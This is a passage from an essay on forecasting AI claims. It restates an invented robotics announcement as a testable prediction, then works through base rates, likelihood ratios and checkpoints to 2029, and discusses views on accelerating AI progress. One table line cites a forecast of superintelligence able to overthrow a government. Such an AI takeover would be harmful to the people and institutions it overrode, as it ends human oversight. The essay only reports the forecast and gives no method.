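After these changes, the new-tasks signal still holds, though more weakly, if the forecaster also considers how varied the new tasks are. The shortcut signal depends on a single doubtful mark.

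Luck could also have produced the match. If every mark were a coin toss, a given signal would match all five results with probability 1/32. With seven signals, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (31/32)⁷, or about 20%. The five methods are also related. BERT and GPT-3 are both Transformers trained on text, OpenAI made both GPT-3 and CLIP, and MoCo's training error resembles word2vec's. Anyone who draws up a list of signals in 2026 also already knows that prompting turned out to matter.

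Choosing only famous methods leaves out those that were never developed far enough to judge. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and move a robot arm. Gwern wrote that year that a successor should be able to handle robotics, coding, conversation, games and web forms. No successor appeared. Gwern later wrote that ChatGPT's success led Google to merge its AI laboratories and put DeepMind to work on a rival chatbot. Nobody knows what level Gato's method would have reached, so it adds no evidence to the table, and there must be many other methods like it.

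### An invented announcement, restated

Suppose that in December 2026 a robotics company announces, "Pretraining on video will give us general-purpose robots within three years." The claim resembles real ones. Runway's *Praxis-1* presents a "world action model", a network that predicts both future video and a robot's actions. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced $90 million of investment and a model that, the company says, can control a robot without having been trained on either that robot or the task.

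As it stands, the invented claim has a method and a date but no test. The version below supplies one. Its thresholds are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Testable wording |
|---|---|
| Ability | A two-armed robot completes at least 70% of 200 tasks at the first attempt |
| Level | Two: the robot gets a written instruction or one video of a person doing the task, and nobody changes the model's weights |
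| Tasks | Each takes a person less than five minutes. Independent testers choose them after the developer has finished the model, in 20 homes, shops and workplaces |
| Deadline | 31 December 2029 |
| Method | The robot's main network started as a model that predicts video, or an abstract encoding of it, and success falls by at least 20 points without that pretraining |

The test counts completed tasks because scores for partial progress can be much higher. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, gave a robot arm 20 tasks whose verbs did not occur in its training data. Their model, DreamZero, made 49% of the possible progress but completed the task in only 22.5% of attempts. In another study, which used a humanoid robot, no model completed any of five tasks, though average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

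A video may serve as an example because of work such as *Zero-WAM* (2026), in which a robot follows a recording of a person doing a task the robot has not practised, which is close to few-shot prompting. But roboticists also use "few-shot" for training that changes the weights, which would not count. Ye and colleagues, for example, apply the term to adapting DreamZero to a new robot with 30 minutes of data.

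Independent testers are necessary because developers choose which results to show. Dream Labs labels its simulated examples "up to 5 picked rollouts each", which is honest but leaves the failure rate unknown. The precision of a test also depends on the number of tasks. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 70%, the measured rate would typically be off by about three points, and by more if tasks in the same building tend to fail together.

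The 70% success threshold is lower than buyers would accept in a household robot because level two concerns the range of tasks a system can do, not how dependably it does them. GPT-3 reached level two while getting many things wrong.

### A base rate from the scored predictions

Laplace's rule turns a small record into a probability:

probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no cases at all it gives 50%, and it never gives 0% or 100%, which would be unreasonable after two or three cases. The imaginary cases matter less as the record grows.

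| Comparison group | Came true | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts by Hinton, Efros and Ruder, with a lenient reading of Hinton's "common sense" | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| The same three, with a strict reading of Hinton | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Pretraining methods that reached level two, with CLIP as a separate method | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| The same, with contrastive learning as one method that did not | 1 of 4 | 33% |
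| Kurzweil's statements about 2009, counting only those marked fully true | About 46 of 172 | 27% |
| Forecasts of household robots by a Wall Street analyst and a South Korean minister | 0 of 2 | 25% |

None of these groups fits a new claim well. Ruder's forecast was only for level one and had already begun to come true when he made it. The two methods that reached level two did so without a deadline. The robot forecasts come from a paper that cited them as examples of failure, so their record was bound to be bad.

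The forecast here starts at 40%, the figure from the only group in which every prediction included a date and a kind of method. That figure also uses the strict reading of Hinton, which suits a claim with a strict test. But two of the five cases behind it are imaginary, so it really means somewhere between 25% and 60%.

### Updating on the signals

A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a piece of evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. To apply it, a forecaster converts their starting probability to odds (40% is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67), multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

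The record gives a rough likelihood ratio for methods that do new tasks without further training. Both methods that reached level two did this, so Laplace's rule gives an estimate of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%. None of the other three did, which gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. The ratio is 75/20, or 3.75. If word2vec's analogies count as a new task, the 20% becomes 40% and the ratio falls to 1.9, so 2 is a cautious choice.

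Robots that learn from video clearly show the signal. Ye and colleagues built DreamZero by taking a video generator with 14 billion weights and training it on about 500 hours of recordings of remotely operated robots. They then tested it on ten tasks that were not in the recordings, including ironing and untying shoelaces. DreamZero made 39.5% of the possible progress, compared with 16.3% for the best rival, which had trained on thousands of hours of additional robot data. The rivals often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

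Results are worse on tests of whether predicted video is useful as well as plausible. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a program that infers the movement between two video frames. They first gave it real recordings of unfamiliar tasks on a simulated benchmark called RoboTwin. On the easier version, a robot following the inferred movements succeeded 65.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% when it replayed the original movements. When they replaced the recordings with a world model's predicted videos and kept everything else the same, success fell below 2%, and it stayed below 7% even with fifty attempts per task. The predicted videos looked reasonable but showed the gripper and its contact with objects incorrectly.

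The same arithmetic gives a ratio of 0.38 for weak results of this kind, or 0.75 if GPT-3's mark is changed from "weak" to "absent". The forecast uses 0.6.

The last piece of evidence is that general-purpose language models, another route to the same ability, now top Playground's index of robot control after a very fast rise. The 2 in the table is a judgement, because no earlier case provides a ratio for this.

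| Step | Likelihood ratio (illustrative) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.67 | 40% |
| New tasks done without further training | 2 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Weak results on tests of useful prediction | 0.6 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Rapid gains by language models at controlling robots | 2 | 1.60 | 62% |

The forecast still depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. The same three ratios raise a base rate of 25% to 44%, and a base rate of 60% to 78%.

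Adding more evidence could make the forecast overconfident. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that follows new commands and has folded laundry on a robot for which it had no laundry data. Le Fil Robotique's *Kairos 3.2* (2026) reports that increasing first-person video from 50,000 to 200,000 hours raised a model's success rate on real robots, after a few examples, from 46.4% to 75.0%. A forecaster could also count Nvidia's GR00T 2 and Dream Labs' model. Giving each of these four and DreamZero a ratio of 2 would raise the probability from 40% to 96%.

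Treating the five results as separate evidence would be double counting, because they all show the same thing, that robots can now do some tasks they have not practised. Their makers also overlap, since Nvidia developed both DreamZero and GR00T 2, and members of the DreamZero team founded Dream Labs. The gain from more video is impressive, but every method in the table improved with scale. The ratio for that improvement is 0.75/0.80, or about 1, so it barely changes the forecast.

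### By any route and by the named route

The 62% is the probability that the ability arrives in time by any route. The company's claim also requires that video pretraining be responsible.

The best evidence for video comes from DreamZero. Ye and colleagues trained rival models on the same 500 hours of robot data as DreamZero, with similar amounts of computation. The rivals, which started from models of still images and text and had no earlier robot training, made less than 1% of the possible progress on unfamiliar tasks. This comparison is close to the removal test in the restated claim, although the networks also differed in other ways. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that a policy built on Nvidia's world model ranked first against outside competition on 30 May 2026 on RoboArena, where people compare pairs of robot models in real settings.

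*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest test on real robots, provides evidence for language models. It reports 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. In each comparison, two systems attempted the same task with the same robot, objects and starting positions, and the evaluators did not know which system was which. Three general-purpose AI agents performed about as well as five specialised robot models, although no system completed tasks reliably. All five specialised models were of the type that starts from images and text, so the study does not show how a video-based model would have performed.

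Language models may have more trouble with movement than with planning. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), the strongest planners spent most of their failed effort on long attempts to control the robot's body. Video pretraining is supposed to teach that skill, so a system that combines it with a language model could plausibly beat either alone.

An even split seems fair, so the forecast gives video pretraining a 50% chance of being responsible if the ability arrives:

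| Result by 31 December 2029 | Probability (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| The ability arrives, mainly through video pretraining | 31% |
| The ability arrives by another route | 31% |
| The ability does not arrive | 38% |

"Another route" has to include methods that nobody has thought of yet. Gwern noted in 2022 that diffusion models had come "out of nowhere" two years earlier and then become the dominant method for image generation, so a list of candidate methods from early 2020 would have missed them. DreamZero itself grew out of a diffusion model.

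### Checkpoints for 2027 and 2028

A forecaster should decide in advance what would change the forecast. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| By the end of | Observation | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Some system completes at least 45% of the test's tasks | 65% | Ability by any route: 78% | 32% |
| 2027 | A published comparison finds that success falls by at least 20 points without video pretraining | 50%, if anyone makes the comparison | Video responsible, if the ability arrives: 75% | 25% |
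| 2028 | Some system completes at least 60%, after a "yes" in 2027 | 70% | Ability by any route: 92% | 45% |

In each row, the forecasts after good and bad news, weighted by the chance of each, must average to today's forecast. For the first checkpoint, 0.65 × 78% + 0.35 × 32% is about 62%, which matches. Forecasters who expect to raise their estimate after good news but do not plan to lower it after bad news should already have a higher estimate.

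Published forecasts of general AI suggest that people find this hard. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks how individual forecasters changed their dates. In 2025 only one of them moved to an earlier date, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Such runs can happen when new developments repeatedly support a change in the same direction, or when people are slow to take in old news.

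Some events will attract attention without deserving much weight. In a debate summarised by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry and do similar simple tasks at roughly human speed. If that happens, he will have been right about something difficult. But speed at a familiar task is not evidence that a robot can do an unfamiliar one, so the forecast here should rise by only a few points.

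### Three common errors

When a method fails, people often conclude that the ability it was meant to produce won't be achieved either. Gato's line of research stopped, but language models are acquiring the ability Gwern had hoped for, which was for one model to converse, write programs and control robots. Someone who dismissed general agents in 2023 because DeepMind had tried one and given up would have made this mistake. It usually shows up as a forecast with a single probability, when the forecaster needs one for the method and another for the ability.

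Sceptics make a similar mistake when they treat a present flaw as permanent. It usually shows in the wording, when "does not" becomes "cannot" without any reason why the next version should have the same flaw. LeCun's remark about a "GPT-5000" is one example. A newer one comes from Zhao and colleagues, who partly repaired the flaw they had found. They added a penalty during training whenever a predicted video implied the wrong movement, and the robots' success rate rose from near zero to 47.0%. Someone who had read only the first half of their experiments might have concluded that predicted video was useless for unfamiliar tasks.

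A flaw is also less likely to last if a hint can fix it. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 fails to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own but succeeds when a person coaches it step by step. Better prompts could fix similar failures in GPT-3. Other flaws persist, such as language models inventing facts. A flaw that has lasted through many versions and large increases in scale deserves more weight than a newly discovered one.

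Enthusiasts more often mistake a benchmark gain for breadth. According to Le Fil Robotique, Kairos 3.2 scored 96.5% on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark, but its success rate on real robots was 75.0%, even with a few examples. A first-place ranking is also weak evidence of breadth. Nguyen and colleagues compared how robot models ranked on different kinds of robot and found agreement of 0.24, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). Rankings without task training also poorly predicted which model would do best after 100 demonstrations. Readers can spot this error when an announcement reports a result on one test and then uses the word "general".

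### When progress is accelerating

Forecasting from the record assumes that the past is a reasonable guide, and many people now doubt that. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

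Patel's evidence is that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, probably mostly because it was using AI. Anthropic reported in September that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Such changes can be fast in mathematics too, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours by autumn 2026.

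Patel concedes that AI has been much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories. But AI companies mainly want training recipes that work, whether or not anyone understands why, so skill at well-defined problems may be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. If so, the next three years could bring as much progress as the previous ten, and a base rate from the 2010s would be far too low.

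Experts disagree widely about how far this will go. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It defines general AI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. The table also includes the view of Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, from Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November.

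| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | General AI, by the panel's definition | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065 |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2047 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
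| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |

Part of the gap comes from definitions and dates. The panel answered in April and May, before the mathematics results that changed Patel's mind. Its short-term forecasts already looked slow by the time the survey closed. Panellists had expected the best model to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, and on 8 May METR reported a model at three hours and six minutes. This resembles the underestimates of 2021 and 2022, but we can't infer from it that the panel's forecasts for 2050 are wrong too.

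None of these milestones requires a robot to pick up a cup. Robot research is also harder to speed up than mathematics, because trials on real robots run in real time. Nguyen and colleagues needed six weeks and up to 30 full-time operators for their experiments. Simulation is faster, but differences in sensing and physics limit how well it predicts how a real robot will behave. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a broader objection in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years, which would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect this to dramatically change the nature of the models.

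Faster progress would also have made only some of the failed forecasts correct. Efros gave his method one year, and it needed about five. At twice the speed it would have taken two and a half years, and he would still have lost his bet.

A forecaster can account for acceleration directly without discarding the record. Suppose an intelligence explosion before 2029 would raise the chance of the robot ability to 90%, and otherwise the chance stays at 62%. With Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion, the combined forecast is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 62%, or 68%. With 50%, the low end of Kokotajlo's range, it is 76%. Both figures count some of the same progress twice, because the 62% already includes an increase for the rapid gains of language models. Without that increase, they fall to 54% and 67%. So two people who disagree sharply about the next two years would differ by only 8 to 13 points about the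 robots, much less than the gap from choosing a different comparison group.

Acceleration may not change the probability that the company's own claim comes true. Superhuman AI researchers could choose whatever method worked best, which might not be video pretraining. If the chance that video was responsible fell from 50% to 35% after an intelligence explosion, the probability that the ability arrives through video pretraining would be 31% on both Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views, the same as before.
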